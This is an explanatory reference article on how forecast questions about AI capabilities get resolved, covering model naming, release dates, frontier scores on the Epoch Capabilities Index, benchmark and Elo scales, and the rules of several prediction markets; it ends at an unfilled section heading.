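# Resolving AI capability forecasts when progress is gradual across model versions

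## What a capability forecast is, and how AI releases became small and frequent

A capability forecast is a prediction about what AI systems will be able to do, or when they will first be able to do it. People make them in essays and surveys, and on prediction markets. These forecasts are hard to settle when they are stated only in ordinary words. If somebody predicts that next year's models will program as well as a professional, people can still disagree a year later about whether it happened. Forecasters therefore write the prediction as a *forecast question*, a question about the future with a written rule for settling it. *Resolution* means applying that rule to what happened, and the *resolver* is the person or organisation that applies it.

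One example of a capability forecast is *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a market on Manifold, a site where users bet play money on future events. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model, which the research organisation Epoch AI estimates from many tests. Traders spread their bets over eight bands, from below 155 to 185 and above. The market resolves to the highest score that Epoch reports as of 31 December 2026. At one point, traders gave 28% to the band from 170 to 175 and 26% to the band above it.

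Under the rule, if Epoch changes its method, the resolver uses the latest official scores and may adjust them if their meaning has changed. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) announced such a change in *The Epoch Brief*. The new statistical method moved the index scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. They also reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, a model from Anthropic. The next band starts at 175, so a revision of that size could change which bettors win. The resolver may therefore still have to use judgment, even though the question has a named source, a number and a deadline.

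Any company's model counts in this market, so the resolver at least doesn't have to decide which one to use. Many other forecasts are about "the next generation" of models, and their resolvers need to know what a generation is.

### Benchmarks, releases and the frontier

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. A model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. When GPT-5 came out, Krietzberg reported in *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* that it scored 74.9% on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that better models no longer stand out. This is why Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into an index, the ECI.

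A *release* is the moment a model version becomes available to the users named in the question. The question needs to name them because access often arrives in stages. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a launch to customers in one programme, Daybreak, with broad availability to follow. OpenAI's own list of releases dates the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT to 7 October, 34 days later. A question about whether GPT-6 would be available by the end of September could resolve either way, depending on which users needed to have access.

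Release dates for older models are also ambiguous. OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 on 28 May 2020, before outside developers could use the model. Epoch AI gives 25 January 2024 as the release date for the version of GPT-4 Turbo labelled November 2023, although OpenAI had opened a preview to developers that month.

The *frontier score* is the highest score that any released model has reached on a given scale up to a given date. The company that holds it can change. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026 on a different index, run by the firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A forecast about the frontier is therefore separate from a forecast about OpenAI's next model, even when the same model settles both.

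### From GPT-3 to GPT-6

People commonly date progress in AI by OpenAI's GPT series of large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and then answer questions, write and code. The table lists the main releases. The dates and scores from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 come from the ECI data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026. Where OpenAI launched several variants on one day, the table uses the strongest variant's score. Astra's score is an early figure from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last column shows whether each model raised the frontier score across all companies' models.

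| Model | Release date | ECI | New record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 (paper) | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.2 | yes |
| GPT-4 Turbo (first version) | 25 January 2024 | 126.0 | no |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | yes |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 137.5 | no |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | yes |
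| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 149.6 | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 | yes |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 | yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 | yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 161.1 | no |
| GPT-6 Astra | from 3 September 2026 | 166 | yes |

The gaps between OpenAI's whole-number GPT versions have shrunk, from 1,020 days between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 877 days between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and 392 days between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Releases between those versions have also become more frequent. By the table's count, which leaves out small, cheap variants, OpenAI released a new model every 125 days on average between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and every 56 days between GPT-5 and Astra (all figures calculated for this reference).

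The numbering is also a poor guide to order. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 ten weeks after o1, and it scored five points lower. The main reason is that o1 and o3 belonged to a separate line of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Sam Altman lays out plans for OpenAI's much-anticipated GPT-5* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, planned to merge the two lines under the name GPT-5. So the number 5 marked a merger of product lines, which OpenAI had announced half a year before the release. Altman had left the name open in 2024, when he answered a question about a release date by speaking of a GPT-5-like model "called that, or not called that".

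Why so many versions? Krietzberg puts it down to competition: companies bring out smaller upgrades sooner so as to stay a step ahead of one another. The calendar of that week fits his account, since Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5. One of the researchers he interviewed, John Licato of the University of South Florida, thought this was simply how science proceeds. Minor changes pile up, and at some point a company decides to call the result a major release. (Licato would have called GPT-5 "GPT-4.2"; whether it was a leap is a question for later.)

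Developers also release models to offer lower prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* presents two models, released on 22 September 2026, as a way to bring Astra's advances to faster and more affordable products. Such launches increase the number of releases but aren't meant to set new records.

Releases have remained frequent since October 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, recorded both models as available on 17 November. By then OpenAI had released seven GPT-6 models in 75 days (calculated for this reference), counting GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI called the new Astra its "new frontier model", eleven weeks after the old one. Other companies released models at a similar pace. The newsletter writer thezvi noted in *AI #190* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's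 Muse Wonder came out in the same week of October, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

### The staircase

A graph of the frontier score over time looks like a staircase. The line stays flat until a company releases a better model, jumps that day, and then stays flat again. A release that falls short of the record does not change the line. Of the roughly 75 models in Epoch AI's data released after GPT-5, up to mid-August 2026, only seven set a record (counted for this reference).

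Those seven raised the frontier from 150.0 to 162.5 in ten months. The steps were 0.3, 2.8, 2.0, 1.2, 2.3, 3.2 and 0.8 points, and one came every six weeks or so (calculated for this reference). Steps that small look like a steady rise when plotted over a longer period. Epoch fits a straight line to the record-setting models since September 2024 and gets a rise of 14 points a year. None of the 13 models in the fit lies more than about 2.2 points from the line (calculated for this reference). Despite the publicity around it, GPT-5 lies almost exactly on the line, which gives 150.07 for the day of its release. The models lie close to the line partly because Epoch fitted it to them, but a large step would still have stood out.

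The steps are also small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Epoch gives GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a 90% interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The next record, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was 0.8 points higher. Nobody can tell from the two scores alone whether that step was a real improvement or measurement error.

A new whole number does not guarantee a tall step. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On the ECI, Lee put Astra at 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the best of its rivals. Two months later Claude Fable 5.2, by its number a minor revision, beat Astra by five points, 174 to 169 on the figures of Bogaart and colleagues, who judged it to be above the earlier trend. (Astra's own score had gone up from 166 to 169 in the meantime, so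 only scores from the same edition of the index should be set against each other.)

### Smooth progress and frequent releases

Frequent releases and smooth progress can each occur without the other.

GPT-4 held the record on the ECI for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point on 29 February 2024. More than fifty other models in Epoch AI's data came out in that time (the day and model counts were calculated for this reference). Most were small models that nobody expected to beat GPT-4, so frequent releases are weak evidence of progress at the frontier. The frontier rose steeply between June and December 2024, when the first reasoning models lifted it from 130.0 to 142.7 in two steps of more than six points each.

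Conversely, if a company's internal models improved a little every week but it released one only every two years, its customers would see a sudden jump. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 23.8 points apart on the ECI, and the frontier covered that distance in ten steps (calculated for this reference). If every company had held back its models in between, the whole gain would have arrived on a single day in August 2025, and few people would have disputed that GPT-5 was a new generation. The sequence of frontier scores reflects what companies chose to release and when, so the growth of capability inside the laboratories has to be inferred from it.

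This matters for forecasts because the word "generation" dates from a time when releases were infrequent and each brought a large improvement. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were almost three years apart, with only the interim GPT-3.5 models between them, so anyone who spoke of "the next generation" in 2021 could expect to be understood.

Suppose that on 1 November 2025, when the record ECI score was 150.3, somebody had forecast that the next generation of models would score at least 160. Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November with a new whole version number and a record score of 153.1. A resolver who counts it as the next generation marks the forecast wrong. A resolver who counts any ten-point gain as a generation, regardless of version number, marks the forecast right as of 23 April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro passed 160. One who waits for GPT-6 marks it right as of 3 September, more than four months later.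 One who requires a single large gain decides that the next generation has not arrived yet, because Astra scored just two points higher than Claude Fable 5.1.

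## Questions tied to a model's name

The November 2025 forecast can end in four ways because a resolver can't look up "the next generation". The question's writer has to tie it to something people can look up, usually a model's name, a calendar date or a level of capability.

A question tied to a name waits for a company to announce or release a model under that name. On Metaculus, a site where people publish forecasts without betting money, the user H559 (2023) opened *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* the day after GPT-4 came out. A question tied to a date takes whatever exists on that day. The Manifold market on the highest ECI score of 2026 works like this, and it will resolve whatever companies name their models. A question tied to a capability level fixes the score and waits for a model to reach it. One market listed on Struct asked whether any model would reach 1520 by 30 September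 2026 on Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. (It has a deadline too, as most such questions do.)

Whether a question names a model, a date or a score can change the answer a great deal. Suppose somebody in 2023 wanted to know how far AI would get beyond GPT-4, which scores 126.2 on the ECI. If the question is about GPT-5, the answer is 150.0, and nobody could have settled it before 7 August 2025. If it is about the frontier at the end of 2024, the answer is 142.7, the score of o1. If it asks when a model will first reach 140, the answer is 17 December 2024, the day OpenAI released o1. By then, 69% of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had arrived (calculated for this reference), but a question about GPT-5 would not have counted it because the model was named o1.

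### Successor or update?

Companies change their naming schemes, so careful question writers add a clause to cover a different name. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* asked about releases in 2023. The expected name was GPT-5, but a model with another name could also count if it was the successor to GPT-4, "as opposed to an update (e.g., GPT-4.5)". The model also had to be available to anyone, for free or by subscription. The crowd's final forecast was 2%, and GPT-5 didn't come out that year.

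No hard case arose under the clause, because the main candidate in 2023 was the preview of GPT-4 Turbo, which was an update under any interpretation. If the question had run through 2024, the resolver would have had to decide whether o1 was an update. That model had a new kind of name, worked in a new way, and was far stronger than GPT-4. The clause's only guidance on what counts as an "update" is an example version number, which doesn't help with a model outside the numbering.

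A Manifold user tried to close this gap in *When will GPT 5 be released?*, a market on the exact month of release. OpenAI's next flagship model would count as GPT-5 if its name dropped the GPT numbering and there would "clearly be no future model named GPT-5". It would not count if its name kept the numbering, as GPT-4.5 did, or if a GPT-5 still seemed to be coming. When a trader asked about a model called "GPT-Orion or something else entirely", the market's creator pointed to this clause.

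But the clause depends on what a company does later, so a statement about one model can change the status of another that is already released. In December 2024 nobody could say whether o1 counted, because Altman had left the name of the next big model open. Two months later he announced a GPT-5, which ruled out o1.

Manifold's *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?* counts a model with another name only if OpenAI or Altman makes clear that it is the one people had been expecting. The market's creator also ruled out test releases, such as the chatbots that appeared on Arena before GPT-4o, and said the criteria might still change to fit the spirit of the question.

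OpenAI used the expected name, so nobody needed these clauses. H559's question and lbiii's (2024) separate Metaculus question, *When will GPT-5 be available to the general public?*, both resolved to 7 August 2025 because OpenAI announced and released GPT-5 on the same day. The same pair of questions about Astra would have resolved to different dates, because OpenAI disclosed that model on 1 August 2026 and launched it on 3 September.

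Traders also asked what would happen if GPT-5 never came out as a single release. Manifold's *Will GPT5 show clear signs of diminishing returns?* was about whether GPT-5 would cost more and more for each improvement. One user, citing a video, wrote that OpenAI now planned rolling releases instead of one big launch. The market's creator replied that without a GPT-5 he might have to resolve the question as N/A, which cancels the bets, unless he could find a release that nearly everyone would accept as equivalent. Another user asked which model would get the credit if OpenAI first added its reasoning method to GPT-4o and released GPT-5 later. This is close to what happened, since o1 arrived eight months before GPT-5.

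In the Manifold market *Will GPT-5 be released incrementally as GPT4.x*, traders bet on whether OpenAI would release checkpoints of GPT-5 (saved states of the model partway through training) under names such as GPT-4.2 and GPT-4.7. One commenter asked how the market would resolve if OpenAI named these versions GPT-5-Alpha and GPT-5-Beta. A worse problem is that outsiders can't see which training run a model came from, so if OpenAI released a GPT-4.7, the resolver wouldn't know whether it was an early GPT-5.

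### Four models that could have been GPT-5

In *GPT-5*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford repeated a rumour that OpenAI had considered GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 for the name GPT-5, but that each fell short of the company's hopes. He argued in a footnote that o1 should have had the name because it came closest to the kind of shift that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had brought. He gave no source for the rumour, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's decisions, but it makes a useful thought experiment. The table shows how questions about GPT-5 would have resolved under each choice of model, using the dates and ECI scores from the previous section.

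| Model that gets the name GPT-5 | Release date | ECI score of "GPT-5" |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 |
| the actual GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |

The release date moves by up to 233 days and the score by up to 12.4 points, more than half the gap between the scores of GPT-4 and the actual GPT-5 (calculated for this reference). The models are the same in every row, so a forecaster could have predicted AI progress perfectly and still been wrong about the release month.

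If the rumour is true, forecasting GPT-5's score also meant forecasting OpenAI's standard for using the name. A company that saves a number for a big enough improvement will use it later, on a stronger model. Wildeford assumed that OpenAI stopped waiting for such an improvement because the pressure to release a GPT-5 became too great. If so, OpenAI lowered its standard, and forecasters outside the company could not see this happen.

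### A forecasting sheet for GPT-4.5

The questions in one forecasting spreadsheet were about GPT-4.5, which didn't exist when the spreadsheet was written. The best score on SWE-bench at the time was 13.86%. Forecasters gave a probability for each yes/no question and a median for each benchmark, with an optional 10th and 90th percentile. The benchmarks included GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions on which the best model then scored 60% and human experts 74%, and WebArena, a set of website tasks on which the best model scored 14% and humans 78%.

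The questions were to resolve on the best system based on GPT-4.5, including later improvements to its training, six months after the first model of that name came out. Including later improvements is sensible because developers often get more out of a model in the months after launch, but the rule doesn't define "based on". GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February 2025, and GPT-5 followed on 7 August, 20 days before the six months ended, so the resolution depends on whether GPT-5 was based on GPT-4.5. Wildeford guessed from GPT-5's speed that it ran on something smaller, probably GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. If he was right, the questions resolve on a model with an ECI score of about 138 instead of on GPT-5, which scored 150.

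The forecasts on the sheet could resolve only if OpenAI released a model called GPT-4.5. The sheet's author had to allow for there being no model to test, but this condition also excludes a model released under another name. If OpenAI had released GPT-4.5 as GPT-5, as the rumour suggests it might have, every forecast would have lapsed even though anyone could have tested the model.

Under a third rule, questions about benchmarks that nobody ran on GPT-4.5 would resolve as ambiguous, so no forecaster would win or lose on them. This is fair if results are missing by chance, but companies choose which results to publish. If a result is more likely to be missing when the model did badly, forecasters who expected low scores get no credit for some questions they would have won. The rule applied only to benchmark questions, so the resolver would have had to decide the others.

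The sheet also let people forecast for GPT-5 or a fixed date instead of GPT-4.5, but these are different questions. A forecast for 27 August 2025 would have been about the frontier, which GPT-5 had just raised to 150.0, while a forecast for GPT-4.5 was about a model that never held the record.

### "The next model released by OpenAI"

A question writer can avoid guessing a name by asking about whichever model comes next. Polymarket, an exchange where people bet real money on events, did this with *Next OpenAI Model*, a market that opened in May 2026. It asked whether "the next model released by OpenAI" would score at least 1450, or at least 1470, on Arena's text leaderboard. The resolver checks the leaderboard at noon, New York time, on the day after the release. If no score appears within seven days, the market resolves No.

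The rules require a public release, but they set no minimum size and don't require a flagship model, so a small, cheap model could settle the question. Under a literal reading, a model that only generates speech could also settle it. That model would never get a score on a text leaderboard, so everyone who had bet on Yes would lose after seven days.

One clause helps a little: if OpenAI releases several models on the same day, the highest score counts. The weaker two of the three GPT-5.6 tiers released in July 2026 therefore could not have distorted the result. The clause doesn't cover small models released on their own. Had the same market opened the day after Astra's launch, the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and Luna would have settled it by 22 September, even though the next Astra didn't come out until November.

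The prices in this market were also inconsistent. At one point traders gave an 85% chance to a score of at least 1470 but only a 78% chance to at least 1450, although any model that reaches 1470 has also reached 1450. Prices like these are poor evidence of what the crowd believed.

### GPT-6 and Claude 5

GPT-6 provided a natural experiment because people could bet on the name and the model separately. OpenAI disclosed Astra, its next major model, on 1 August 2026 without saying whether it would be called GPT-6. *GPT-6 Release Date Odds* (Hari, 2026) compares two sets of contracts on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange. One set paid out if OpenAI released "a model called GPT-6 or greater" by a given date, while the other paid out if it released Astra, "regardless of the commercial name".

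On the afternoon of 2 September, traders put the chance of a GPT-6 before 1 October at about 88% and the chance of Astra before 1 October at about 98.5%. Nobody expected a GPT-6 that wasn't Astra, so the two prices differ only by the probability of the name:

P(GPT-6 by 1 October) = P(Astra by 1 October) × P(the name is GPT-6, if Astra is released by then)

Dividing 0.88 by 0.985 gives 0.89, so traders put the chance that OpenAI would use the number at 89%. Hari gave a panel of six AI models the public record but not the prices, and the panel put the chance at 39%. That estimate had some basis, because the only reporting on the name, from July, was that OpenAI hadn't decided and that GPT-5.7 was a possibility. OpenAI launched the model the next day as GPT-6 Astra, as the traders had expected.

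The name mattered less under some rules than others. Orrery's *GPT-6 released by…?* lists a Polymarket question under which a product counts if OpenAI names it GPT-6 or if people accept that it follows GPT-5 as GPT-4 followed GPT-3. The rule excludes GPT-5.5 and similar labels. The comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 gives a rough idea of the improvement required but doesn't quantify it. Under Polymarket's *OpenAI’s Astra released by…?* (2026), even a model named GPT-6 counts only if it is Astra, or if OpenAI or credible reporting confirms that it is the same model. The table, worked out for this reference from the rules' wordings, applies the four rules to three names that OpenAI might have chosen.

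| Question | "GPT-6 Astra" | "GPT-5.7" | "Astra" alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 on Kalshi | yes | no | no |
| GPT-6 on Polymarket | yes | probably not | only if recognised as a successor |
| Astra on Kalshi | yes | yes | yes |
| Astra on Polymarket | yes | yes, once confirmed | yes |

The definition of a release also mattered because Astra's launch was staged. OpenAI promised paying ChatGPT users access "over the coming days", in a post that Willison (2026) quoted in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a model referred to as "GPT-6" before June 1st, 2026?* required commercial access for only "some users", so a launch like this would have been enough if it had not come three months after the deadline. The Polymarket questions required access for the general public. Willison was using Astra in ChatGPT by 5 September, so the two definitions would have given release dates only days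 apart.

A question that requires a specific name can fail to count the release it was meant to track. Manifold's *Will OpenAI release a product named ChatGPT6?* accepts "ChatGPT-6" and other spellings. But ChatGPT is OpenAI's app and GPT-6 is a model inside it, so a strict resolver might never find a product that qualifies. Traders who put the chance at 86% probably expected a lenient resolver.

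Polymarket's *Claude 5 released by…?* was harder to resolve than the GPT-6 question, though it has the same structure. The product must be named Claude 5, or people must recognise it as a successor to Claude 4, as Claude 3 was to Claude 2. In May 2026 traders put the chance of a release by the end of June at 18%. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The name has the right number but also a new word in the middle, so a resolver could reasonably ask whether this was Claude 5 or the first model of a separate line. On 12 June Anthropic suspended access on a directive from the US government, according to a later market listed on Orrery. The suspension shouldn't affect the outcome, because the rule requires only that the public got access by the deadline, but someone who asked the question in order to plan around Claude 5 would have been able to use it for only three days.

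Manifold's *Claude Fable released by June 17?* did not have this problem. People had already seen the name in model listings, the rule accepted "Claude Fable 5" as a variation, and the market resolved Yes on release day.

By September question writers had become more specific. Polymarket's *GPT Astra 6.1+ released by...?*, opened the day after Astra's launch, requires both the word "Astra" and a version number of at least 6.1, and it excludes the Sol, Terra and Luna models. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore counts, but GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, which came out in September and October, don't. On this wording the 31 October contract resolves No and the 31 December contract resolves Yes (worked out for this reference). The rule is clear, but it depends so heavily on one company's product names that a single change of branding could make it useless.

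### What names are good for

Despite these problems, people keep using names because they are public and easy to check. Metaculus resolved H559's question on the day OpenAI announced GPT-5, and its own *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) one day later. Capability questions can take much longer. On Metaculus, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023) asked *When will OpenAI release an AI that significantly improves on GPT-4's factual accuracy?* The answer was 13 May 2024, the day GPT-4o came out, but the question wasn't resolved until 8 August, 87 days later. The question also drew 49 forecasters, compared with about 1,200 for H559's. However, it recorded an improvement that didn't count toward any GPT-5 question, because GPT-4o was named as another GPT-4 model.

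Questions tied to a model's name are also the right choice for anyone who cares about the launch itself. A rival company planning its own release wants to know when GPT-6 will come out, regardless of how good it is.

The main objection is that the developer controls the answer. OpenAI could have made every "GPT-6" contract on Kalshi worthless by giving the same model a different name. Its employees may also know the answer before anyone else. Drew reported in *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* that a handful of accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. When GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th, four of them made over $13,000 between them. On the morning before Astra's launch, buyers were offering 19 cents for Kalshi's GPT-6 contract for 1 October. By half past twelve it was trading at about 84 cents, although Hari could find no new statement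 from OpenAI. The jump could have been caused by a leak or just by traders following one another. Either way, a price that moves like this shouldn't be read as a forecast of AI progress.

Some questions depend on a model's name even though they seem to be about capability. Manifold's *Will OpenAI announce a new GPT-5-level model before 1 July 2026?* defines "GPT-5-level" as any model that OpenAI places in the GPT-5 family or a later generation, so even a weak model with that label would count. A market on Struct is about the next "Mythos-class" model, and Anthropic decides which of its models belong to that class.

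Names are much safer when the model already exists. A developer can't decide after the fact which model was GPT-4, and anyone can look up its score. The question writer only has to specify the version, since OpenAI sold several models under that name and GPT-4o scores 2.6 points higher than the original.

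## Scales for measuring how much better one model is

A forecasting question can use the difference between two existing models as a measure of progress. For example, someone could ask when a model will be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 was above GPT-4. This question makes sense only if equal differences mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, which isn't true of many scales.

An *ordinal scale* gives only an order. Finishing places in a race are ordinal because they show who came first but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. On an *interval scale*, equal differences are equal amounts, so a rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. The zero is arbitrary, though, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A *ratio scale* also has a true zero, which makes ratios meaningful. Ten kilometres is twice as far as five, and the ratio is the same in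 miles.

A threshold set as a gap needs at least an interval scale, because the resolver has to check whether

new model − baseline model ≥ later reference model − earlier reference model

Converting an interval scale to other units, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, multiplies every gap by the same number, so comparisons between gaps don't change. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, which keeps the order but changes the gaps from 10 and 10 to 300 and 500. If only the order means anything, neither set of scores is more correct, so there is no answer to whether the gaps are equal.

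### Benchmark percentages

A benchmark percentage is a ratio scale when it is read as a count of solved tasks. A model that solves 60 tasks out of 100 has solved twice as many as one that solves 30. But it isn't necessarily twice as good at anything, because the gain in skill behind each point depends on which tasks the designers included. Lizka (2026) points out in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that designers may include many tasks of similar difficulty, so that a small gain in skill around that level produces a large jump in the score. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, had 300 problems in its main set at the time. A 20-point jump means that a model solved 60 more of them, but perhaps all 60 depended on one skill that earlier models lacked.

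The table shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. It gives Epoch AI's published scores for three models on FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for a school mathematics competition. The gains are this report's own calculations.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini | GPT-5 | Gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini | Gain from o3-mini to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
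| OTIS Mock AIME | 7% | 77% | 91% | 70 points | 14 points |
| FrontierMath | 1% | 11% | 27% | 10 points | 16 points |

On OTIS Mock AIME, the step to o3-mini was five times as large as the step to GPT-5. On FrontierMath, it was smaller.

The main reason is that percentages have a floor and a ceiling. Once o3-mini had scored 77% on OTIS Mock AIME, no later model could beat it by more than 23 points. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) notes that the limits aren't always 0% and 100%. Random guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, and errors in a benchmark can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

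A saturated benchmark hides differences between models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 scored 92% and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small programming model, scored 91%, although Epoch AI put them six ECI points apart. A benchmark that is too hard for the models also hides differences. GPT-4 and Llama 3-8B both scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, although Llama 3-8B is nine ECI points lower.

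Saturation can also make a threshold impossible to reach. The score on OTIS Mock AIME rose by 84 percentage points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. GPT-5's successor would have to score 175% to repeat that gain (calculated for this reference).

### Elo ratings

An Elo rating comes from contests between players, so it has no ceiling. Chess players have used such ratings for decades, and Arena applies the same idea to its users' votes. If the ratings of A and B are R(A) and R(B), then

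P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

A 100-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 0.56), or about 64%. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead gives 91% (calculated for this reference). In games that can end in a draw, these figures are expected scores, and a draw counts as half a win.

The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning among both beginners and grandmasters. This makes Elo an interval scale for the odds of winning, with every 100 points multiplying the odds by about 1.8. Polymarket's question about OpenAI's next model had thresholds of 1450 and 1470 on Arena. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer a model at 1470 to one at 1450 about 53% of the time (calculated for this reference).

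One model can win much more often than another while being only slightly better. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) imagines two job applicants, Alice and Bob, and supposes Alice is 10% more productive. An employer who can detect 1% differences will nearly always choose Alice, so her "job Elo" will be far above Bob's. An employer who notices only 50% differences will rate them almost equally. Similarly, if Arena voters ask easy questions that both models answer well, the gap between the models' ratings shrinks even though neither model has changed.

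### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI calculates the ECI from benchmark percentages, but it allows for how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α (alpha) is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The formula accounts for saturation because the curve flattens towards 0% for much weaker models and towards 100% for much stronger ones.

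Solving for C turns a score back into a capability:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

Here p is the score as a fraction, p / (1 − p) is the odds of success, and ln is the natural logarithm. For ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, Epoch AI gives a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that scores 25% has odds of one to three. The logarithm of 1/3 is −1.10, and dividing by 0.21 gives −5.2, so the model's capability is 140.2. A model that scores 75% has a capability of 150.6, which is 10.5 points higher before rounding. The gap between the two models depends only on the slope, because the difficulty cancels in the subtraction. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning tasks, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so models with those two scores on it would be 27 points apart (all calculated for this reference).

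On the index, equal percentage-point gains on a benchmark no longer count as equal gains in capability. On ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 75% corresponds to 5.2 points on the index, while going from 75% to 95% corresponds to 8.8.

Converting scores to log-odds also brings the two mathematics benchmarks in the table closer together. The step from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o3-mini is 3.8 on OTIS Mock AIME and 2.5 on FrontierMath, and the step from o3-mini to GPT-5 is 1.1 on both (calculated for this reference), so the first step is now larger on both benchmarks. On the ECI, which also uses many other benchmarks, the two steps are 10.5 and 9.1 points in the same data.

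The difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the index, estimated them together with the capabilities from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusted these values to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on large values. No model needs scores on every benchmark. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has scores on the medium one and a hard one, their scores on the medium benchmark link all three. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume the steady rise over time that appears in the results.

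The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, because α(C − D) stays the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or if we double every C and D and halve every slope α. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by assigning WinoGrande, an easy benchmark of common-sense questions, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1.81 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

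Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. It fixes the scale by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The 20-point gap between them is a convention, like the 100 degrees between the freezing and boiling points of water, so it has no margin of error. New benchmark results move other models relative to these two anchors but don't change the anchors themselves. Epoch AI warns in its *FAQ* that it may revisit the anchors.

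The same FAQ describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise of 10 points should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. A threshold set as a gap in points relies on this claim. Ho and colleagues suggest measuring progress in "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jumps", and they put o1-mini half a jump above GPT-4. They acknowledge that it's hard to say what a model two jumps beyond the current best could do.

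A single number also can't show what kind of improvement a model has made. In Ho and colleagues' data, Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Equal gaps on the index can therefore reflect improvements in different skills.

### METR's time horizon

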